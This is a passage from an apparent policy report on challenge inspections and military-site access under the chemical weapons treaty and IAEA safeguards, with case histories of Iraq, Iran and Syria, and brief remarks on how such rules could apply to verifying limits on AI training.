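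The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. The requesting and inspected states may not take part, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. Even an inspected state with many allies on the Council could find it hard to gather 31 votes in that time. Preparations for the inspection continue while the Council deliberates.

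Most of the remaining deadlines run from when the inspectors reach the point of entry, such as an international airport. The table gives the latest times that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at an undeclared site, a category that would include most military bases.

| Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state has received the request and the site's location |
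| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state has begun to record all vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The inspected state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors have reached the perimeter and can begin monitoring the exits themselves |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors have access inside the requested perimeter |
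| 84 hours after the inspection period begins | The inspection has ended, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The state that wants the inspection draws the first perimeter, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected state objects, it can propose a different perimeter, which must enclose the whole requested area and should normally stay close to it. The two sides can negotiate for up to 24 hours at the point of entry, then for up to another 72 hours at the site. If they still disagree, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final.

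Even if the inspected state wins this argument, it must still provide access within the original perimeter by the 108-hour deadline, which is the sum of the maximum times for the journey (36 hours) and the dispute (72 hours). But a wider perimeter keeps inspectors farther from the buildings until they get in. While they wait, they must work in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, unless the inspected state allows more.

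Delay is more useful, because a government can take up to 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. At most declared facilities, by contrast, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and begin their visit after a briefing of no more than three hours. The longer wait applies to undeclared bases, where the most sensitive military work is likely to take place.

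The exit rules are meant to stop the inspected state from using this delay to remove the evidence, but they leave a gap. The state does not have to record departures in the first 24 hours after it learns the location. For the next 24 hours it can keep the records itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video. Inspectors might not reach the site to watch the gates until 48 hours after the state received notice, and the British had found that a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition in that time.

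Once inspectors arrive, they may examine departing vehicles, but not people or their personal cars. Stockton's study had recommended exempting private passenger vehicles for constitutional reasons. The exemption matters little for evidence too large to carry out in a car, such as a truckload of shells.

Inspectors have 84 hours after they enter the site. Tucker (2002) pointed out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that this includes nights and meals. If both sides used every hour available, the team would leave the site about eight days after it arrived in the country.

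### What the inspected state may hide, and what it owes in return

When the two sides negotiate access inside the perimeter, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to its constitutional obligations on property and searches. It may also take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security, but may not use either ground to conceal a violation. Part X gives these examples of what the state may do:

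- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronic systems;
- log off computers and turn off devices that indicate data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of the substances into which they break down;
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the spaces and contents within a sensitive building;
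- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

Every item on this list except the limit on samples also appears in the British paper of 1989 or in Cooper's article, sometimes in almost identical wording. This overlap is good evidence that the British exercises helped to shape managed access, though other countries' trials may have produced similar ideas.

The limit on samples protects secrets by restricting what a laboratory may determine. A test that shows only whether a listed nerve agent is present reveals nothing about the composition of an explosive or a rocket fuel in the same sample. It can also work after the weapons are gone, because traces and breakdown products may remain. The weakness is that a newly invented agent might not be on the lists. Waldegrave had told the Conference on Disarmament in 1989 that the treaty would have to cope with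 such developments.

If the inspected state gives less than full access to a place, an activity or information, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by alternative means. The same duty covers each object, building, container or vehicle that inspectors have not fully examined. The state might lift part of a shroud, for example, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. It may therefore cover a missile, but it must still try to show that the missile carries no chemical warhead. By 1990 portable instruments were making this easier. Cooper thought that with such instruments the inspectors at the air force station could have established that the payloads of the nuclear weapons were not chemical.

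The British also learned that a host's behavior affected how much access it had to give. Cooper advised governments to decide beforehand on the smallest part of a missile, an aircraft or a room that they had to hide. They could begin with a restrictive offer and relax it gradually if the inspectors were not satisfied. John Walker of the Foreign Office later summed up the British experience at a workshop that Tucker organized: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors in the trials had begun to suspect that someone was steering them.

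Governments also worried about the observer, one person whom the state requesting the inspection may send to watch. The observer can stay in contact with that state's embassy throughout the visit and make recommendations to the inspectors. This gives a rival state a presence at the site, though the observer sees only what the inspected state permits. The inspected state can also refuse the observer, in which case the inspection goes ahead and the final report records the refusal.

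The inspectors send a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. That state can ask the inspectorate not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspectorate decides whether to agree. The inspectors must report the facts they found and assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do their job. The Council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider making the requesting state pay some of the costs.

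The treaty has a rule for settling disputes over the perimeter but none for disputes over access to a particular room. If the inspected state keeps a room closed and offers evidence that does not convince the inspectors, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They can report this to the Council, whose members must then decide whether the state was protecting an unrelated secret or hiding a chemical weapon.

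## Nuclear inspectors and military sites from Iraq to Iran, 1991 to 2026

The UN Security Council decided in advance that Iraq could not keep weapons inspectors out of any room, even to protect military secrets. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The IAEA searched for the nuclear program. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), searched for the rest and assisted the IAEA. From August 1991 the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place either body wanted to inspect.

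Iraq was already obstructing inspectors in June 1991, when its personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September inspectors found a large collection of papers on the nuclear weapons program, but Iraq would not let them take it away. They stayed in the site's parking lot for four days until the Security Council threatened enforcement action, according to a United Nations chronology. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. Inspectors eventually found signs that someone had removed material in the meantime.

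### Four inspectors at a sensitive site

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan, and Iraq admitted to a much larger biological weapons program than it had declared. UNSCOM then began to look for the people and offices that had hidden the evidence, and sent inspectors to ministries and the security services. In March 1996 Iraq delayed inspection teams at five sites, for as long as 17 hours, and in June it refused to let them into others.

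Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, went to Baghdad that month and issued rules for sites that Iraq declared "sensitive". No more than four inspectors could enter such a site. The US Department of Defense's declassified note *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities* (2011) explains that Ekeus thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He argued that the rules committed Iraq to accept inspections at any site. Iraq then used the rules to delay and limit access.

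The delays gave Iraq time to destroy evidence. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river. People can destroy paper records within minutes, and computer files even faster.

In December 1997, Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, told Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz that the rules "had not worked". Aziz replied that Iraq had five categories of site, which Butler listed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997).

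| Category of site | Access that Iraq offered |
|---|---|
| Normal, such as factories and military camps | Unrestricted |
| National security, such as Republican Guard and intelligence sites | Under the 1996 rules, but never to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and "sovereign", including ministry headquarters | None, and no overflights |
| Civilian sites and private homes | Only with the owner's permission |
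| Foreign-owned | Left to UNSCOM and the owners |

Aziz did agree to improve the rules for national security sites. The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi official present would set the size of each team according to the site's size and complexity. As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could also enter with an escort to make sure nobody moved or burned anything. In March 1998 a team used the new rules at several sites, including the Ministry of Defence. UNSCOM judged that the rules had worked satisfactorily, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998). The rules were probably not the only reason the inspections went well, because an American strike force was by then waiting in the Persian Gulf.

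### Diplomats at the palaces

Aziz refused to give Butler even a map of the presidential sites because it would help the United States bomb them, which is the danger at the center of Coe and Vaynman's model. He said he could supply one if the president of the Security Council guaranteed in writing that no such bombing would ever happen.

By mid-February 1998 the United States and its allies had sent more than 30,000 personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf area, according to Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*. On February 23 Aziz and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed a memorandum that opened eight named presidential sites. The memorandum, included in Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, repeats the Council's demand for unrestricted access and commits UNSCOM to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns"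 about security, sovereignty and dignity.

Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* then set out the entry procedures. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decided whether a visit was necessary and when it would take place. Iraq received notice of the visit and the size of the team. At least two senior diplomats had to accompany each team as observers, who could report what they saw but not stop the work. If an Iraqi official objected to the search of a building, the team had to consider the objection but made the final decision itself, a power inspectors do not have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

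The first visits began on March 26 and covered all eight sites in about a week. Twenty diplomats and about 71 inspectors took part, and the inspectors looked briefly into some 1,000 buildings. Their leader, Charles Duelfer, described the results in a report attached to Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Iraqi escorts often outnumbered inspectors by five to one or more. Outside Baghdad the inspectors found no documents or computers, and most buildings in the capital were empty too. Iraq had had more than a month to prepare, and said it had cleared the sites because it expected an attack.

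The visits established where the boundaries ran and what most buildings were for, which would have helped later inspectors arriving without notice, but Duelfer did not regard them as a search. Iraq insisted that a diplomat be present in every building, a condition that is not in the procedures and would have made surprise inspections difficult. It also maintained that it had agreed to visits only for a limited period. When Duelfer asked for 24 hours' notice of any change to the boundaries, an Iraqi general had the request left out of the signed document because it implied a continuing right of access.

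Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament inspections in August 1998 and all its other work in October, then relented in November under another threat of force. In December, a team asked to enter a Ba'ath Party headquarters where UNSCOM believed it had solid evidence of banned material. Iraq invoked the 1996 rules and demanded a formal letter saying what the inspectors were looking for. According to *The Iraq Crisis* (Butler, 1998), they never got satisfactory access, and Iraq had emptied two other sites before they arrived. In the same weeks, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported that Iraq had given his staff the cooperation they needed (United Nations, 1998). The difference may be explained by the sites involved, since his inspectors were mainly monitoring known facilities while UNSCOM's were trying to enter party and security offices.

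UNSCOM withdrew on December 16, and the United States and Britain began military action the same day, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999). Inspectors did not return until November 2002. By then a new resolution had overridden the special arrangement for presidential sites and let inspectors stop all movement around a place they wanted to search, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). On December 3, as an invasion force gathered, Iraq let a team into the Sijood palace in Baghdad after a few minutes' wait. The United States and its allies still invaded the following March, so governments that later had to decide whether to open their own bases could see that access had not protected Iraq.

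### What Washington may leave out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless offered to accept IAEA safeguards in the United States, in response to complaints from West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

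The resulting agreement came into force in 1980 and excludes facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance to the United States". The US government lists the eligible facilities and can remove one whenever it sees fit. The IAEA chooses which of these to inspect, and has inspected very few.

The Additional Protocol grew out of the IAEA's failure in Iraq. Before 1991, Iraq had worked on a bomb at a site the agency was inspecting, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and lets them go beyond declared nuclear material. The United States accepted the model but added a national security exclusion, and its protocol came into force in January 2009. Under this exclusion, the protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national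 security significance to the United States" or to "locations or information associated with such activities".

This national security exemption is broad. Because it covers information as well as places, the United States can leave an excluded site out of its declarations, so the IAEA may not learn that there is anything to ask about. The phrase "associated with" can cover a lot, and the agency has no procedure for contesting a US decision to use the exemption. Another clause lets the United States use managed access for the same activities, so it can choose between showing part of a site and showing nothing. If it shows nothing, it has no duty to resolve the agency's questions by other means, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention places that duty on the inspected state.

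The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear regime, since the United States may lawfully possess nuclear weapons and the IAEA is not trying to prove that it has none. But in an agreement that limited American AI training, the same wording could exempt from inspection the computing that the agreement was supposed to limit.

However, a country can open individual storerooms at a weapons site to inspectors without opening the whole site. From 1994 the United States let the IAEA inspect surplus uranium and plutonium stored at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Rocky Flats, three sites that had made material or parts for nuclear weapons. The inspectors checked the contents of particular vaults without seeing weapons work. This was easier because the material stayed in place in its own rooms, unlike the workloads in a data center.

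### What other countries owe

A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control, so it cannot keep civilian uranium from inspectors by storing it on an army base. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at any location the agency specifies. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's requirements at neighboring locations or by other means.

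Such a state may ask for managed access for three reasons: to keep information useful to bomb makers from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The model protocol does not list military secrecy among them.

The main military exception concerns the material itself. A state that uses paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement to withdraw uranium, for a submarine reactor for example, has to follow a procedure:

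1. It tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the material is not subject to a promise of purely peaceful use and will not go into an explosive device.
2. It makes an arrangement with the agency that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
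4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency's agreement to the arrangement is required, but it covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Canada considered nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan. Brazil and Australia, which intend to build or buy them, opened talks with the IAEA on such arrangements in the 2020s.

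As Carlson objected, inspectors cannot follow the fuel into a submarine, but they do know how much has left their control. Under the American exclusion, they do not know even that. A similar clause in an AI agreement could require a government to report how many chips it had withdrawn for classified work without revealing the work.

North Korea showed how little the IAEA can do when a country refuses an inspection. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear center that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear program. It kept the inspectors out and announced in March that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

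### The buildings at Parchin

Iran was less direct at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran where it makes explosives and munitions. The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had tested explosives there for a nuclear weapon. Iran had signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and was applying it voluntarily, but had not ratified it.

In January 2005 the agency named four areas of interest at Parchin. Iran let it choose one to visit and asked it to keep the number of buildings small. The inspectors selected five buildings, moved freely in and around them, and took environmental samples. In November they visited buildings in a second area. They found no nuclear material on either occasion.

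These visits resembled the random selective access that Britain had tried out at its own bases, and they showed that letting inspectors choose freely does not help if the right building is not among the choices. In November 2011 the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests at Parchin in about 2000. The building thought to contain the chamber was outside every area the agency had identified in 2005, when it was working from satellite images.

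The agency asked to see this building in early 2012, and Iran refused. Over the following months, satellites photographed demolition and earthmoving around it. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, after the IAEA's board voted to report the country to the Security Council.

The IAEA gained access to Parchin in 2015 as part of the bargaining over the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran and the IAEA agreed confidentially on how to take samples at the site. In September, Iranian staff swabbed the building, and an Iranian spokesman said no inspectors were present. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, confirmed that Iranians had taken part in the sampling but said an established procedure had let the IAEA authenticate the samples. He then entered the building and saw signs of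 recent renovation but no equipment.

Critics objected that Iran, the party under suspicion, had collected the evidence itself. The results suggest that the samples were still useful. They contradicted Iran's account that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives, and they included two particles of what appeared to be processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion. In its December report the agency put more weight on the construction work since 2012, which it said had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The three-year delay probably did more harm than letting Iranians take the samples.

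The 2015 deal set a 24-day limit for resolving future disputes over access to undeclared places. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree, a commission of the parties had seven more to recommend a solution, and Iran then had three to carry it out. Five votes on the eight-member commission were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. Requests could not be aimed at "interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". Iran could use this phrase to argue against a visit to a base, but it had no right to refuse one on that basis. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol again in February 2021.

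### No access to the bombed sites

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran had declared and the IAEA had been inspecting. The agency estimated that just before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium. A new Iranian law then required the Supreme National Security Council to approve any further inspections.

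In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on terms for inspectors to return, but Iran soon declared the agreement void and took no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had nevertheless returned to many facilities that the strikes had not hit. A new war began on February 28, 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

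The situation was little better in late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

Iran argues that routine inspections under attack are "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Grossi calls access Iran's legal obligation. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say he sees no technical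 reason to keep inspectors out.

Grossi has the better legal case, because Iran's safeguards agreement contains no exception for wartime. But Iran's fear is more credible than it would have been before June 2025. An inspector who located the missing uranium would also show Iran's enemies where to strike next. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the bombing reduced the access Iran could safely give just as other governments came to need more. Bargaining also matters. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi has said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran requires access, while Tehran insists that key sites stay closed until there is a final one. Iran would have less reason to tie access to a final deal if safety were its only concern.

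### Duty, pressure and the power to refuse

The strength of a country's legal duty to admit inspectors does not explain how much they saw. Iraq had the most sweeping obligation and still blocked them for years. Iran now keeps them out of declared sites it is bound to open, but in 2005 it let them into Parchin under a protocol it had not ratified. The United States never promised to open its secret sites, so it can keep them closed without violating an agreement.

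Outside pressure explains more. Iraq gave way in early 1998 and again in late 2002, when it faced an attack that it could still hope to avert by admitting inspectors. Iran allowed the sampling at Parchin when it stood to gain relief from sanctions. After Iran was bombed, it could no longer avert that attack by granting access, and it had new reasons to hide what was left. These are only a few cases, and each had other causes, but they suggest that threats are more likely to secure access before an attack than after one.

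The Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspections, but it could not force the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Either country would have to agree before inspectors could enter its military data centers, and it could insist on an exclusion like the American one for nuclear inspections before signing.

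## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection, 1997 to 2026

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, any member has been able to request an inspection of another member's military sites, including those of the United States, Russia and China. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had done so by July 2025. No member had requested an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's other formal inquiry, either.

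Public reports through the end of November 2026 describe no request since then, although the war in Sudan gave governments a strong reason to make one. The Washington Post obtained videos, documents and messages suggesting that the Sudanese army had made and tested chlorine bombs. Human Rights Watch (2025) had already urged all members to support a challenge inspection, and The National (2026) pointed out in September that Sudan could not simply refuse one. Several members instead asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step the treaty also allows. On November 23 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help in looking into the reports, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Executive Council was still examining the allegations a week later, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

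In July 2026 the State Department said that Sudan's own investigative committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection, the Sudan Tribune (2026) reported, although the United States could have requested that inspection itself. Sudan replied that Washington had ignored its offer to receive American experts, and it said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Such offers commit a government to little, but they make it harder to argue that members held back because they expected an open refusal.

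### What a request could cost

Caves and Carus argue in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (2022) that a challenge inspection can easily backfire. The requesting state may name the wrong site. If it names the right one, the inspected state can use the treaty's procedures to keep inspectors out for up to five days and remove the evidence. A search that finds nothing may then clear a government that is cheating.

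An inspection that finds nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of the inspected state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is 80 percent sure a rival is cheating and thinks inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding proof if it were. After a search that finds nothing, the government should still be about 74 percent sure. But the rival will announce that inspectors have cleared it, and governments that never wanted a dispute will be glad to agree. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a member can simply ask again, because the treaty sets no limit on the number of requests. He is right about the law, but Caves and Carus expect a second request to win less support, and they are probably right too.

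A government may also fear making a false accusation, because an innocent target would be angry and the Council can penalize abusive requests. In January 2002 the American official John Bolton complained that some members wrongly treated any challenge inspection as close to an abuse of political power.

Intelligence agencies also have reason to be cautious, because a request must set out the evidence behind it and could expose their sources. A fictional case used in the workshop that Tucker organized in 2002 shows the difficulty. American suspicions about a chemical complex rested on a tip passed on by an American pediatrician, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers, and infrared images of work at night. The request would go to all 41 members of the Executive Council, which at the time included Iran, Russia, China and Cuba. The United States could leave out the intercepted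 call to protect its source, but that would weaken its case.

The accused state, or an ally, could also request an inspection in return. The first state would then have to open one of its own bases even if it had no chemical weapons, which again raises the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. Greengarden suggests that several states make the original request together, so that none is an obvious target for retaliation, and expects the Council to block a groundless counter-request.

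The voting rules make it doubtful that the Council could block a retaliatory request. Stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes. In 2016 the Council ordered inspections of Syrian sites linked to chemical weapons by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions. Even a majority of that size would be three votes short of blocking a Syrian counter-request. The high threshold keeps a hostile Council from blocking honest requests, but it also makes spiteful ones hard to stop. Still, there is no public proof that fear of retaliation ever stopped a particular government from making a request.

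Caves and Carus add that a successful inspection could also backfire, because a state caught in a flagrant violation might leave the treaty and build chemical weapons openly.

### The accusations against Iran

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and of holding several thousand metric tons of agent. Iran denied the accusations. The United States repeated them but never requested an inspection. Tucker suggested that the United States may have been unwilling to disclose the intelligence behind its assessment.

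He may be right, but the case fits other explanations equally well. American officials were willing to accuse Iran in public, but a public accusation is much safer than an inspection, which might disprove it. They were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years later, so they could have been wrong about Iran's. Caves and Carus write that by 2022 the American finding against Iran concerned long-standing failings in its declarations, and that recent public intelligence assessments did not highlight Iran as a significant military chemical weapons threat.

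If the claim about thousands of tons was mistaken or out of date, an inspection could have embarrassed the United States and exposed its sources. Outsiders cannot tell which worry mattered more, because a government with excellent secret evidence and one with poor evidence would both have avoided requesting an inspection. The Iranian case shows that a state can make a serious accusation for years without using its right to request one.

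Cuba likewise accused the United States of violating the treaty at its military base at Guantanamo Bay but did not request an inspection. The treaty covers places that a member controls outside its territory, so a Cuban request would have tested whether the United States would open one of its bases to inspectors.

### Missiles instead of inspectors in Syria

Syria is a better test because much of the evidence was public. It joined the treaty in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons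 program.

Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argued that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of carrying out the strikes. They knew the sites' exact locations. Victims had posted thousands of videos, so the governments could have supported a request without revealing secret sources. At least 12 Council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and backed the strikes, and 11 were enough to keep the Council from blocking an inspection.

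The weakness in his argument is that OPCW inspectors had already visited the Barzah research center near Damascus, the target of 76 of the missiles. The Council's 2016 decision required inspections of the center twice a year, with access to every building and room. On January 19, 2017, Syria received notice of a visit planned for January 29, but postponed it on security grounds. The inspectors arrived on February 25 and did not see every area. A second inspection in November found none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists and no suspicious activity.

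After the strike, scientists from the center said it had worked on medicines. Greengarden thought Syria had probably kept chlorine there. Chlorine is not on the lists and has many lawful uses. The inspectors' clean results had not convinced the three governments, which bombed the center five months later. A challenge inspection that found nothing might not have settled the argument either.

However, a challenge inspection would have faced a delay of at most five days instead of more than five weeks. The requesting states could also have chosen a site that the Council had not already named. Greengarden conceded that Syria might have blocked the inspection illegally.

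The Syrian case weakens the idea that members avoid challenge inspections mainly to protect intelligence sources. It strengthens two other explanations: governments had reason to expect that a search might fail, and they already had other ways to send inspectors to Syria. The Council had ordered inspections there, and the OPCW had run a fact-finding mission in the country since 2014. The OPCW sent a team to investigate Douma within days, although security problems delayed the team's entry into the town.

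After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors freer access. The OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors visited a military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In May the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that more than 100 further sites may have been linked to Assad's program.

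Syria had been hiding weapons that inspectors might have found. But a government choosing among more than 100 possible sites in 2018 could easily have picked the wrong one. Bombing suspect sites also made later searches harder. The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the Security Council that bombed storage sites were probably full of unexploded munitions, which had to be cleared before inspectors could work safely.

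Neither case shows how a government would have treated a challenge inspection of a secret base. No state requested one, so no government refused one or opened a base, and governments may have avoided making the requests they expected to fail. Several countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Pakistan, have run practice challenge inspections, but these cannot settle the question because the hosts had agreed to take part and the teams were small. They usually had only about ten inspectors, while Tucker's fictional case involved 30 for a single industrial complex.

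### Cheaper questions and a right in reserve

Members have often preferred asking questions to requesting a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, a state must answer another member's request for clarification, and a member can also take its doubts to the Executive Council. Neither route requires anyone to name a site or open a base. Mauritania took the second route in its *Note Verbale* (2025), asking the Council to consider the allegations against Sudan.

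This procedure works poorly when the suspected government has something to hide. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Siberia with a Novichok nerve agent. Forty-five members jointly questioned Russia, which answered evasively and kept the OPCW away from the scene. Caves and Carus report that some members considered a challenge inspection, but none requested one.

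Members were still relying on requests for clarification in 2026. On March 5 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom jointly asked Russia for another clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Council about the exchange again in May.

China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state may request a challenge inspection only after it has exhausted consultation. The European Union replies that the treaty encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection. It also points out that an early draft said states "shall" try to settle their doubts, and that negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". The European reading fits the text better, but an accused state can still use the disagreement to claim that its accuser skipped a required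 step.

The OPCW has also sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions can work very well when the host wants help. British authorities gave inspectors direct access to the scene in Salisbury, England, where someone used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in 2018. Russia gave them no such access after the Navalny poisoning. The availability of easier methods explains why members don't begin with a challenge inspection, but not why they still don't request one after a government has evaded their questions.

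The most favorable interpretation is that the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations without being used. Bolton called challenge inspections a deterrent to would-be violators. They did not deter Assad, and Caves and Carus consider the evidence of Russian responsibility for the poisonings compelling. The threat of inspection may have discouraged other governments from building large stockpiles at fixed sites, where inspectors would be most likely to find them. But nobody can count the programs that governments decided not to start, and the treaty's other inspections may also have discouraged them.

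Tucker warned that the longer the right went unused, the more politically charged a first request would become and the more proof the requesting state would need. The members' preparations suggest that few expect one soon. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told it where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had no record of radio frequencies that a team could use. These gaps could delay an inspection, but they are more likely a result of the long disuse than a cause of it.

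The availability of easier alternatives and the fear of a failed search best explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection. Protecting sources probably mattered in some cases, such as Iran's, and any state with many secret bases has reason to fear retaliation. None of these reasons depends on the treaty's rules for access at the site. A future agreement could copy those rules and still produce no inspections if one government had to accuse another first, which is why some proposals for AI would trigger inspections automatically.

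### The President's power to refuse

American law contains a national security exemption that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (22 U.S.C. § 6727).

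The threshold is low, since a possible threat is enough. The section applies to both routine and challenge inspections, at private plants and military bases. It does not require the President to offer other evidence of compliance in place of access.

This appears to conflict with Article IX of the treaty, under which only the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection. Under international law, a state generally cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Greengarden quotes a 2019 military news report about an exercise at Joint Base Charleston, an American base, that described the principle of challenge inspections as "anytime, anywhere inspections with no right of refusal."

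The best defense of section 6727 is that its opening words, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", can be read as barring the President from using it to hide a chemical weapon. The section also allows the President to refuse an inspection but does not require it. A President could admit inspectors under managed access every time, and the United States would then never break the treaty. Section 6726 makes it unlawful to willfully obstruct an authorized inspection, which supports the view that Congress expected inspections to take place.

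This defense works only as long as the President does not use the power. If he refused a challenge inspection that the Council had allowed to proceed, the United States would violate Article IX even if the site held no chemical weapons. The opening words do not solve this problem, because the President would judge for himself whether a refusal was consistent with the treaty's objective, and other members would have to rely on his judgment.

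The IAEA accepted the American exclusion for nuclear inspections in advance, whereas the other members of the chemical treaty never agreed to Section 6727, a domestic American law.

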